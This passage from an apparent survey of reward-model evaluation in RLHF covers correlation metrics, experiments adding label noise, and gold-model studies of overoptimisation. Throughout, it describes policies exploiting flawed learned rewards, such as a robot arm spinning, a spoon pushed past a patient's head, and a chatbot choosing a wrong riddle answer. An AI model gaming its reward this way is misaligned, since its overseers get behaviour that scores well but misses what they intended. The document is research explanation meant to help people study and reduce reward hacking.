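P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X and Y are the numbers of pairs tied only in the first ranking and only in the second. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the 72.4% accuracy of Ouyang and colleagues' reward models would correspond to 0.45.

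In 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the coefficient to evaluate rewards for setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin and driving on a motorway. For each task, they ranked 500 trajectories by the learned reward and again by the true one. The trajectories came from policies at different stages of training on the true reward, so they included poor and good behaviour. But a policy trained on the learned reward might do something that none of these policies did, as with Mirage.

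The coefficient doesn't always require a known reward, because it can also compare a reward directly with human choices. Label noise then limits the coefficient just as it limits accuracy. If people split 60–40 on every pair and the test uses one label per pair, even the best possible reward has an expected coefficient of only 0.2.

### What remains for single answers

Training usually treats a chatbot's answer to a single question as a one-step episode, in which the prompt is the starting state and the answer is the only action. There are therefore no impossible transitions for DARD to avoid and no later states for STARC to average over.

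Potential shaping becomes an offset for each prompt, such as 5 extra points for every answer to the egg question. Like any constant added to both scores, it leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. It doesn't affect the trained policy either. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy makes each answer's probability proportional to:

π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Adding 5 to every answer's reward multiplies all these quantities by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

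A tester can therefore subtract each reward function's average for a prompt from its scores on that prompt before calculating the correlation, as EPIC does. Without this step, the correlation can be seriously misleading. Suppose the true rewards of two answers are 101 and 100 for an easy prompt, and 1 and 0 for a hard one. A reward model that gives these answers 100 and 101, then 0 and 1, scores the worse answer higher on both prompts. Its correlation with the true reward is almost 1 without the subtraction and −1 with it.

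A multiplier that differs between prompts can cause problems. Doubling the rewards for the egg question alone wouldn't change which answer is best, but under the formula above it would move the policy further from its starting point on that question than on others. It wouldn't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. A correlation calculated over all prompts also gives the most weight to prompts whose answers differ most in reward.

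### When nobody knows the true reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC can measure how well a reward model captures what people want only if the tester already has a reward function that expresses it. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a function is rarely available outside benchmarks, and they suggest two alternatives.

The first is to train a stand-in for the true reward on a large set of human data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward model is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the new model is within 0.15 of the true reward. But the 0.05 is also a distance from the true reward, and human comparisons alone may not establish it.

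The second is to compare reward models with one another. If several methods produce similar rewards, Gleave and colleagues consider those rewards more likely to be correct. Similarity is better evidence when the models learned from different people and different kinds of data, because models trained on labels from annotators who all favour long answers would also resemble one another.

If people want different things, there may be no single true reward from which to measure a learned reward's distance. In the 60–40 example where each camp is certain of its preference, a reward model that prefers the short egg answer has an EPIC distance of 0 from the rewards of 60% of people and 1 from those of the other 40%.

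## Experiments that add known noise to preference labels

### Spoiling labels on purpose

The true reward behind people's choices is unknown, but experimenters can define one for a simulated task. A program uses that reward to label pairs of clips correctly, and the experimenters then corrupt some of the labels by a known rule. They train a reward model on the resulting labels, then train a policy to maximize the reward it predicts. Because they know the true reward, they can separately measure how often the reward model ranks unseen pairs correctly and how much true reward the policy earns.

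For chatbots, experimenters usually start from an existing preference dataset, treat its labels as correct, and flip some of them. They know which labels they flipped, but not which were wrong already. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping a random 30% would raise the share of wrong labels to 40%.

### A simulated teacher with adjustable faults

Early experiments of this kind used a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced it with a simulated teacher whose faults the experimenter can switch on one at a time. The teacher first adds up the reward in each clip:

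S = sum over steps t of γ^(H − t) · r_t

H is the number of steps in the clip and r_t is the true reward at step t. With γ at 1, every step counts equally. With γ at 0.9, later steps count for more, and in a clip of 50 steps the last ten carry about 65% of the total weight. The teacher then chooses with this probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S_A − S_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra parameter, β, that sets how consistently the teacher chooses. (It is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty.) When β is 0, the teacher picks either clip with equal probability. As β grows, the probability that the teacher picks the clip with the higher sum approaches 1.

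| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β unlimited, γ = 1 | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Random choice | β = 1 | Errs often on close pairs and rarely on clear ones |
| Short memory | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by how the clip ends |
| Skipping | Reward threshold | Discards the pair if both clips are poor |
| Ties | Difference threshold | Records a tie if the two sums are close |
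| Mistakes | 10% of labels | Reverses labels at random |

Both thresholds equal a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a clip of that length, so they rise as the policy improves.

Lee and colleagues tried these teachers with two training methods, PEBBLE and an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. Both methods repeatedly collect labels on the policy's own behaviour, refit the reward model and train the policy further. There were two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. For walking, the main measure was the normalised return:

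normalised return = true reward earned after training on preferences / true reward earned after training on the true reward

If direct training earns 800 points and training on preferences earns 600, the normalised return is 600/800, or 0.75. Dividing by the direct-training score adjusts for the difficulty of the task. For the robot arm, the measure was the share of successful attempts.

Wrong labels did the most harm. Both methods performed fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-calling teachers, but often performed poorly with the random-choice and mistaken ones. Lee and colleagues do not place the short-memory teacher in either group. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, the skipping and tie-calling teachers were more useful than the perfect one, possibly because a perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which pushes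 the reward model to separate them.

Softening labels, a standard remedy for wrong ones, made little difference when Lee and colleagues tested it on one walking task with the mistaken teacher, whose labels were 90% reliable. They treated the winner of each comparison as 95% certain instead of 100%, following Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers.

The amount of noise also depends on which pairs the teacher labels. Both methods select pairs on which several reward models disagree, and Lee and colleagues found that selecting uncertain pairs produces more near-ties. This selection still led to better walking than random selection with the tie-calling teacher, but it would raise the error rate of the random-choice teacher, which errs most on close pairs.

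*B-Pref* scores the policy and does not compare the reward model's test accuracy across teachers. A low return could therefore come from a wrong reward or from the difficulty of training a policy on a reward that keeps changing.

### Accurate reward models and failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured both accuracy and policy performance. The main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must touch a target, and two care tasks, in which a robot spoon-feeds a patient or scratches an itch on the patient's arm.

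To make the training data, they took a policy that had learned from the true reward and had it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, so its behaviour ranged from expert to useless. Comparing every pair among 324 recordings produced 52,326 labels. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they fitted the reward model once and collected no further labels while the policy trained. The table shows results with perfect labels.

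| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These policies failed even without added noise. To check whether the reward model or the policy training caused the failure, Tien and colleagues compared the learned reward for the failing and successful policies. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so training had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

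The same check gave the opposite result in a running task. The reward model had a validation accuracy of 99.7%, but the policy trained on it succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward was 816 for the better policy and 191 for the worse one, so the reward model had ranked the two correctly and the policy training had failed to find the better behaviour.

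Tien and colleagues then added noise with the formula from *B-Pref*, using random choice (β = 1), a milder form of short memory (γ = 0.99), skipping, and 10% mistakes. Policy performance fell steeply, but test accuracy stayed high, and with the random-choice and skipping teachers it was at least as high as with perfect labels. Reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. The less accurate models had also learned from fewer comparisons, so noise was not the only difference.

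The random-choice teacher mislabelled only 2.7% of pairs in a medium dataset and 2.9% in a large one. Yet collecting more of these labels appeared to make the policy worse, even though the share of errors hardly changed and more data normally helps average out random errors.

### How the policy leaves the tested region

In the feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approaches the mouth from the front. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, which is never negative. The learned reward relies on the signed difference in position, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. The two measures agree in front of the face, so test accuracy is high. They disagree behind the head, where the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves further from the mouth. A policy that maximises the learned reward therefore pushes the spoon towards the head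 and past it.

In Reacher, faster rotation happened to go with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin. Suppose the learned reward mistakenly adds 0.01 per unit of speed. If speeds in the test recordings differ by at most 10 units, this changes the difference in reward between two recordings by at most 0.1 per step. That rarely changes a ranking, so the test pairs barely reveal the error. A policy that spins at 1,000 units gains 10 points per step from the same error.

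To measure how far the new policy's behaviour had moved from the training data, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell that behaviour apart from the recordings, then estimated a KL divergence from the classifier's outputs. In the feeding task, random-choice labels raised the divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 when the reward model's input included irrelevant features such as joint angles, and from 7.0 to 8.0 when it didn't. In Reacher, the divergence rose from 6.8 to 8.9 with the medium dataset but fell from 7.4 to 6.7 with the large one. The explanation therefore fits three of the four comparisons.

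Noise and irrelevant features together did more damage than either alone. One plausible reason is that no sensible reward can explain a wrong label, so a flexible model fits it using whatever irrelevant feature differs between the two clips. Tien and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

EPIC, the correlation-based distance between reward functions, gave misleading results for the same reason that test accuracy did. On the steps in the training recordings, the reward learned from random-choice labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the one learned from perfect labels (0.165). On steps that occurred during policy training, it was farther away (0.164 versus 0.130). As with Mirage, the distance depended on which steps the tester supplied. The differences are small and averaged over three runs in one task, so the reversal is better evidence that the choice of steps matters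 than of the exact effect of noise.

Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for leaving the training data by adding their divergence estimate to the training objective. Performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

Collecting labels during training is another possible remedy. Once the Reacher policy starts to spin, a teacher could compare spinning with reaching and correct the reward model. This may help explain why perfect labels worked fairly well for Lee and colleagues, although their tasks and training methods also differed. Wrong labels still harmed their policies, even though they collected labels during training.

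### Flipping the labels of language reward models

Language reward models can keep most of their accuracy under much heavier noise. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models on them, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance was unaffected until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels.

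Their own figures are less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. If the peak were 70%, the most robust model would fall to 67% and the least robust to 55%. Random guessing would score 50%, which is 71% of that peak. The 78.9% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HH-RLHF. A version of the same model already tuned for chat kept 92.7%.

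Random flips do relatively little harm to rankings because they leave the more popular answer ahead. They pull preferences towards 50%, just as they do observed accuracy. With 30% flips, a preference of 90% becomes 66%, and one of 55% becomes 52%. In both cases, the margin above 50% shrinks to 40% of its original size. A reward model therefore needs about six times as many labels to identify the more popular answer with the same confidence, and rankings of close pairs become unreliable first.

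Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a related result about regret, here the true reward lost by always choosing the answer with the highest learned reward:

regret ≤ constant × (squared error of the learned reward)^(1/(3 − 2α))

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the best answer usually wins by a clear margin. For a squared error of 0.001, the bound is proportional to 0.1 when α is 0 and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. A reward model can therefore have larger errors and still meet the same bound when preferences are clear. But the error in this formula covers every available answer, so the bound gives little assurance if the reward model is badly wrong about answers that nobody labelled.

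Shen and colleagues also found that the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as noise increased. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The original model was overconfident and noise reduced its confidence, so the lower error doesn't show that noise improved the model.

### Noise in graded labels

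Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test with labels that record the strength of a preference. The labels in HelpSteer2 run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. Their reward model learns the cut-off points that divide differences in reward into these seven levels. They trained it from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after replacing some labels with random ones.

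A random label can still be right, because when an annotator had a preference, three of the seven levels favour the same response, three favour the other and one is a tie. The second column below gives the expected share of such labels that favour the wrong response. The other columns give accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
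| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 25% random labels, accuracy matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by almost 4 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at this noise level as matching the baseline. With half the labels replaced, the model kept most of its advantage over guessing on RewardBench. When all the labels were random, they contained no information about which response was better, and accuracy fell to about chance.

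Small differences in these results mean little. For example, the model trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, higher than the model with half its labels intact, which scored 61.9%.

### Robust accuracy and robust policies

Tien and colleagues' policies collapsed with less than 3% wrong labels, while Shen and colleagues' reward models kept most of their accuracy with ten times as many. These results are compatible because reward model accuracy was robust in both studies, and the damage in Tien and colleagues' study appeared when they trained policies. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Afsharrad and colleagues trained a policy on their noisy reward models, so their results can't establish that a chatbot trained on such labels would be as good as one trained without the added noise.

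The robot results also don't establish that it would be worse. A robot policy that starts with no skill can learn almost any behaviour, whereas RLHF starts from a capable language model and usually penalises large changes to it. A chatbot might never learn the equivalent of spinning at high speed, or it might do so in a way that no robot could, such as by adopting a writing style absent from the comparisons.

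The loss of confidence could affect a chatbot even if every ranking stayed correct. Flipping 30% of labels turns a 90% preference into 66%, which reduces the Bradley–Terry difference in reward from 2.20 to 0.66. With a KL penalty of fixed strength, smaller differences move the policy less. Developers could weaken the penalty to compensate, but no single change would restore every difference, because flips shrink large differences proportionally more than small ones. The difference for a 99% preference falls to less than a fifth of its original size, from 4.60 to 0.83, while the difference for a 55% preference falls to about two-fifths, from 0.20 to 0.08. Best-of-n sampling would be unaffected because it uses only the rankings.

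### Errors that people share

The main objection to these experiments is that most simulated errors are independent and favour no particular kind of answer, while human errors are often correlated and biased. Independent flips tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, does not. Good performance with 30% of labels flipped at random is therefore weak evidence that a reward model would tolerate even a much smaller number of errors that favour the same kind of answer.

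Afsharrad and colleagues tested what they call systematic noise, but their test doesn't address this objection. They moved labels one level up or down with equal probability, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse a preference. Even when they moved every label, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, about the same as without noise.

The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* come closer. The random-choice teacher's errors cluster on close pairs, as people's probably do, and the short-memory teacher's errors favor clips that earn their reward late. Suppose clip A earns 1 point per step for 40 steps and nothing for the last ten, while clip B earns nothing for 40 steps and 1 point for each of the last ten. A has four times as much reward. With γ at 0.9, the weighted sums are 3.4 for A and 6.5 for B, so the short-memory teacher chooses B every time, and repeating the question would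 not reveal the error. Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment with hedging words also used labels biased in one direction, and it measured the effect on the trained policy.

Disagreement between groups requires a different design, because no single reward produced the labels. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A reward model would give the answers almost equal scores, and small random variations in the data would determine which one ranked first.

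Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simulated such cycles by combining the preferences of several groups. They compared ordinary reward modelling with a method that uses no reward model and instead samples several behaviours from the policy, compares them with one another and rewards each by its share of wins. With cyclic preferences, the policy trained on a reward model always settled on one fixed choice, while the other method learned to vary its behaviour so that no alternative would beat it more than half the time. When the researchers instead flipped labels from a single known reward, the two methods learned about equally well, so a test with only random flips would have missed the difference.

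## Experiments that train against a stand-in for human judgment

Measuring how noisy labels affect a language policy, and not only a reward model's accuracy, requires scoring the policy's answers at many points during training. A gold reward model makes this practical by standing in for human judges.

### How the design works

The starting policy generates two answers to each prompt, and the gold model scores both. The higher-scoring answer is labelled the winner. The experimenter trains a second reward model, usually much smaller, on these labels, not on the gold scores. The experimenter then optimises a policy on the second model's scores, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and uses the gold model to score the resulting answers.

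Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Their gold model came from the InstructGPT project, and their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters. They always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the difference. They had also tried labels with some randomness, but the results were noisier.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small learner picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, with a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When given 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the learned score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34.

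### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues describe it with the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly the learner's errors reduce it later.

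Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at 1.25, when d = α/(2β) = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, the gain falls to 1.16.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The prediction was accurate, which is better evidence for the formula than fitting a curve afterwards would have been. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

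Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimising against them did less damage. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but both policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

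Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same change in gold reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

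Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the value of collecting new labels during training. If developers divide training into k rounds and retrain the learner before each one, the predicted gain increases by β · d · log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions.

### Flipping the gold model's labels

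Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with publicly available models and flipped 25% of the gold labels at random. They chose 25% because human annotators typically agree with one another 60–75% of the time. But two annotators who each err independently on 25% of pairs disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them, so they agree 62.5% of the time, near the bottom of that range. To imitate annotators who agree 75% of the time, an experimenter would flip only about 15% of labels.

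Coste and colleagues tested whether combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation compared with using one. They trained five on the same labels, with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With reward models of 44 million parameters, best-of-n sampling on the combined scores gave a final gold reward about 30% higher than sampling on individual models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the other two methods did not.

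Under PPO with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which considerably lowered the gold reward. The cautious combinations of five reward models needed a penalty of only 0.01, probably because the five fit the wrong labels in different ways, so an answer that one overrates by accident seldom gets a high score from all of them. A bias in the labels, such as a preference for length, would probably affect all five models, and combining them would not remove it.

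### Accuracy as a predictor of the policy

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested directly whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained against it.

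They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of eight public preference datasets, flipping a different share of the labels for each. The flips overlapped, so training sets with 10% and 25% of their labels flipped would differ on only 15% of pairs. Each model was used in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as learners, which made 90 combinations. The policy was the same Llama model, optimised either by best-of-n with 1,280 samples or by PPO without a KL penalty.

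To score each combination, Wen and colleagues used the normalised drop ratio:

(gold reward after optimising the learned reward − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after optimising the gold reward − gold reward at the start)

If the starting policy scores 2.0, the policy optimised on the learner scores 3.2 and the one optimised on the gold model scores 4.0, the ratio is (3.2 − 2.0)/(4.0 − 2.0) = 0.6. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 1 means that optimising on the learner worked as well as optimising on the gold model, and a negative ratio means that the policy ended up worse than it started.

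The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, where 1 would mean that more accurate learners always produced better policies. Learners with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. Wen and colleagues also scored how the most accurate learner's policy ranked, with 1 meaning it always came first and 0.5 meaning it always came second. The score was 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO, so picking the most accurate learner often meant missing the best policy.

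These correlations are less certain than one might expect from 90 combinations, because the same ten models appear in all of them. An appendix gives a second set of PPO results for the same reward models. Without a KL penalty, the correlation there is 0.48 instead of 0.61, a difference Wen and colleagues do not explain. With a penalty of 0.05, it is 0.67. A difference of 0.1 between two PPO correlations may therefore mean little.

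The ten models also differed only in their flipped labels. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was a much weaker predictor when reward models differed in the amount of training data than when they differed in the size and type of the underlying language model. This is a concern when comparing reward models from different developers, because they usually differ in their training data.

### Which test comparisons predict best

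Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy can mislead if the test answers differ substantially from those the policy writes. A natural remedy is to test the reward model on the policy's own answers. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, this gave a correlation of 0.64 under best-of-n, compared with 0.70 for answers from another model, Vicuna, and 0.75 for the original benchmark answers. Under PPO, the policy's own answers gave the highest correlation, 0.65 compared with 0.61 for the original answers, but the difference was smaller than the variation between samples of test answers.

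The quality of the answers had a clearer effect. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO when it compared very good answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises harder, producing more answers near the top of the gold model's range, where the learner has to make finer distinctions.

Changing the test prompts could weaken the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and policy performance. Under best-of-n, policy performance in mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, code and safety prompts. Under PPO, accuracy in no category predicted performance in mathematics well, and accuracy on mathematics prompts had the lowest correlation, at 0.15. When Wen and colleagues reworded test prompts without changing their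 meaning, the correlation changed little under best-of-n, but under PPO it declined steadily as they reworded more prompts.

They also tested with five new responses per prompt instead of two. Five responses form ten pairs, and the tester can also compare whole rankings. The table gives rank correlations with the normalised drop ratio for some of the measures. The ξ correlation is a recent measure of how closely one ranking follows another.

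| Measure | Responses per prompt | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ξ correlation | 5 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | 5 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Extra responses helped only slightly. Calibration error was almost useless as a predictor, probably because it depends on the size of score differences, which does not affect best-of-n selection. Gao and colleagues expected rescaling the scores to have little effect on their PPO runs too. A KL penalty would have made the size of the scores matter more, but neither group used one in its main PPO experiments.

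Human labels cost money, so Wen and colleagues compared test sets that used the same number of judgments. They simulated an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks the better response 88% of the time when the gold rewards differ by 1, and 73% of the time when they differ by 0.5. A sorting program used these noisy choices to rank the responses. Ranking five responses takes about seven judgments, which could otherwise cover seven prompts with two responses each. Under best-of-n, more responses per prompt still gave better predictions, though with a small budget the advantage shrank quickly as the number of responses grew. Under PPO, more responses per prompt gave no significant advantage.

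### From accuracy to lost reward

Wen and colleagues also calculated how much reward a given accuracy should cost in a simple case. Suppose the learned reward r is the gold reward r* plus an independent error z, and both r* and z follow normal distributions:

r = r* + z

Gao and colleagues had used the same case to describe regressional Goodhart. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An answer with a very high learned score is probably good, but the score probably also overestimates its quality, because choosing the highest score selects for both quality and positive error.

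Write ρ for the correlation between the two rewards. Then:

ρ² = variance of r* / (variance of r* + variance of z)

For two random answers, the difference in gold reward and the difference in learned reward also have correlation ρ, and the learner ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. To find how often that happens, picture a round cloud of points and two directions with an angle θ between them, where cos θ = ρ. A point's positions along the two directions represent the two differences. They have opposite signs in two wedges of angle θ each, out of a full circle of 2π. The learner is therefore wrong with probability θ/π, which gives:

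accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Wen and colleagues write the accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but the two expressions are equal.

If the selected answers score c points above average on the learned reward, their expected gold reward is ρ²c above average, so a fraction ρ² of the apparent gain is real. The normalised drop ratio instead compares the gain in gold reward with the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. Under best-of-n, this ratio is ρ when both rewards are optimised with the same number of samples.

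For example, let r* and z both have a standard deviation of 1. Then ρ² is 0.5, ρ is 0.71 and accuracy is 75%. The best of 16 answers by learned reward scores 2.50 above average on that reward but only 1.25 above average on the gold reward. Choosing by gold reward instead would give an answer 1.77 above average on the gold reward.

| Accuracy | Share of promised gain that is real (ρ²) | Share of the gain from optimising the gold reward (ρ) |
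|---|---|---|
| 65% | 21% | 45% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The accuracy in this formula is agreement with the gold reward, which a tester with only human labels can't observe. In the earlier example, random label errors reduced a true accuracy of 90% to an observed 70%. With the observed accuracy, the formula would imply that only 35% of the predicted gain is real, whereas with the true accuracy it gives 90%.

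### Where the formula fails

The gold reward falls in Gao and colleagues' curves, which would not happen in the Gaussian case, where a higher learned reward always means a higher expected gold reward. They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, where optimisation produces answers unlike the training data and the learner's scores become unreliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the learner may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

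A rare error can produce such a decline while barely affecting accuracy. Suppose gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model scores answers perfectly except that it gives one in every 1,000 a score of 10, whatever its quality. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, and the model ranks half of those correctly by chance, so its accuracy is 99.9%. The Gaussian formula would predict almost no loss. With best-of-100, a mis-scored answer is among the candidates 9.5% of the time, and the average gain in gold reward is about 2.3. With best-of-1,000, one is present 63% of the time, and the gain falls to 1.2.

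Accuracy doesn't capture this because it weights all wrong rankings equally, and Shang and colleagues argue that some do far more harm than others. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), comparing average rewards has a similar weakness, because differences among the highest-scoring answers influence the policy more than other differences do.

Some of Wen and colleagues' best-of-n results did not fit the relationship that the Gaussian case predicts. With the gold model trained on unflipped labels, optimisation caused almost no decline in gold reward. With the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every learner, including learners with accuracy similar to those in the first case. The researchers suspect that other forms of Goodhart's law were involved.

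Part of the mismatch may come from the units, because Wen and colleagues normalised the scores before calculating the observed ratio. If that gave both rewards the same standard deviation, the Gaussian case would predict a ratio of ρ instead of the ρ² used for the predicted curve. At 75% accuracy, the predicted ratio would then be 71% instead of 50%.

A small gap between predicted and real gains isn't enough to make a reward model useful. A model that gives every answer the same score has no gap, because it predicts no gain and training against it produces none. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that benchmark designers use the degree of overoptimisation as a tool and not as the end goal.

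### How much gain the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Ali Aouad and colleagues propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their law, the achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

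The proof treats the gold rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a fraction p of these responses is relevant, and the policy has to choose one of them. A starting policy with no information about the rewards gets the average reward.

The KL budget limits the gain because a policy that stays close to the starting one can't put much more probability on the best responses. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Setting t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest bound, σ√(2K). Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.83, so its gain can't exceed 1.92σ. Choosing the best of 16 by the gold reward itself gains 1.77σ, which is close to the limit.

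The amount of data sets a separate limit on the policy's expected reward. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about other responses, so the policy can expect only average reward from them. At best, it finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This limit grows very slowly with M.

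To prove that a policy can come close to both limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which reveals their full order. The policy then draws a random group of relevant responses, small enough to stay within the KL budget, and picks the best. Because log √M is half of log M, this method can fall short of the upper limit by a factor of about √2.

Bradley–Terry noise changes the constant in the guaranteed gain but not the form of the law. The constant depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of gold rewards. Each response is in about √(2M) noisy comparisons, so its share of wins predicts its rank more reliably as M grows. This argument assumes that errors are independent and that labels favour the better response on average, so it doesn't cover a bias that annotators share.

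If the amount of data limits the gain, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons multiplies the gain by √(log 100,000 / log 10,000) = √(5/4), or 1.12, an increase of about 12%. This simple version leaves out p. If only one response in 1,000 were relevant to a prompt, the upper limit would rise by 32% instead. If the KL budget limits the gain, the extra labels don't raise the upper limit.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained learners on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the 70-billion-parameter gold model. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that each learner reached under best-of-n. For the smallest learner, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Curves based on log M and √M explained 99.0% and 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%.

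A repeat of the test used labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest learner, √log M then explained 95.1% of the variation and log M explained 95.4%, which was not a statistically significant difference. With clean labels and larger learners, √log M fitted significantly better. The evidence is therefore strong that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker for the exact form, especially with noisy labels. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would increase the gain by 12% if it were proportional to √log M, and by 25% if it were proportional to log M.

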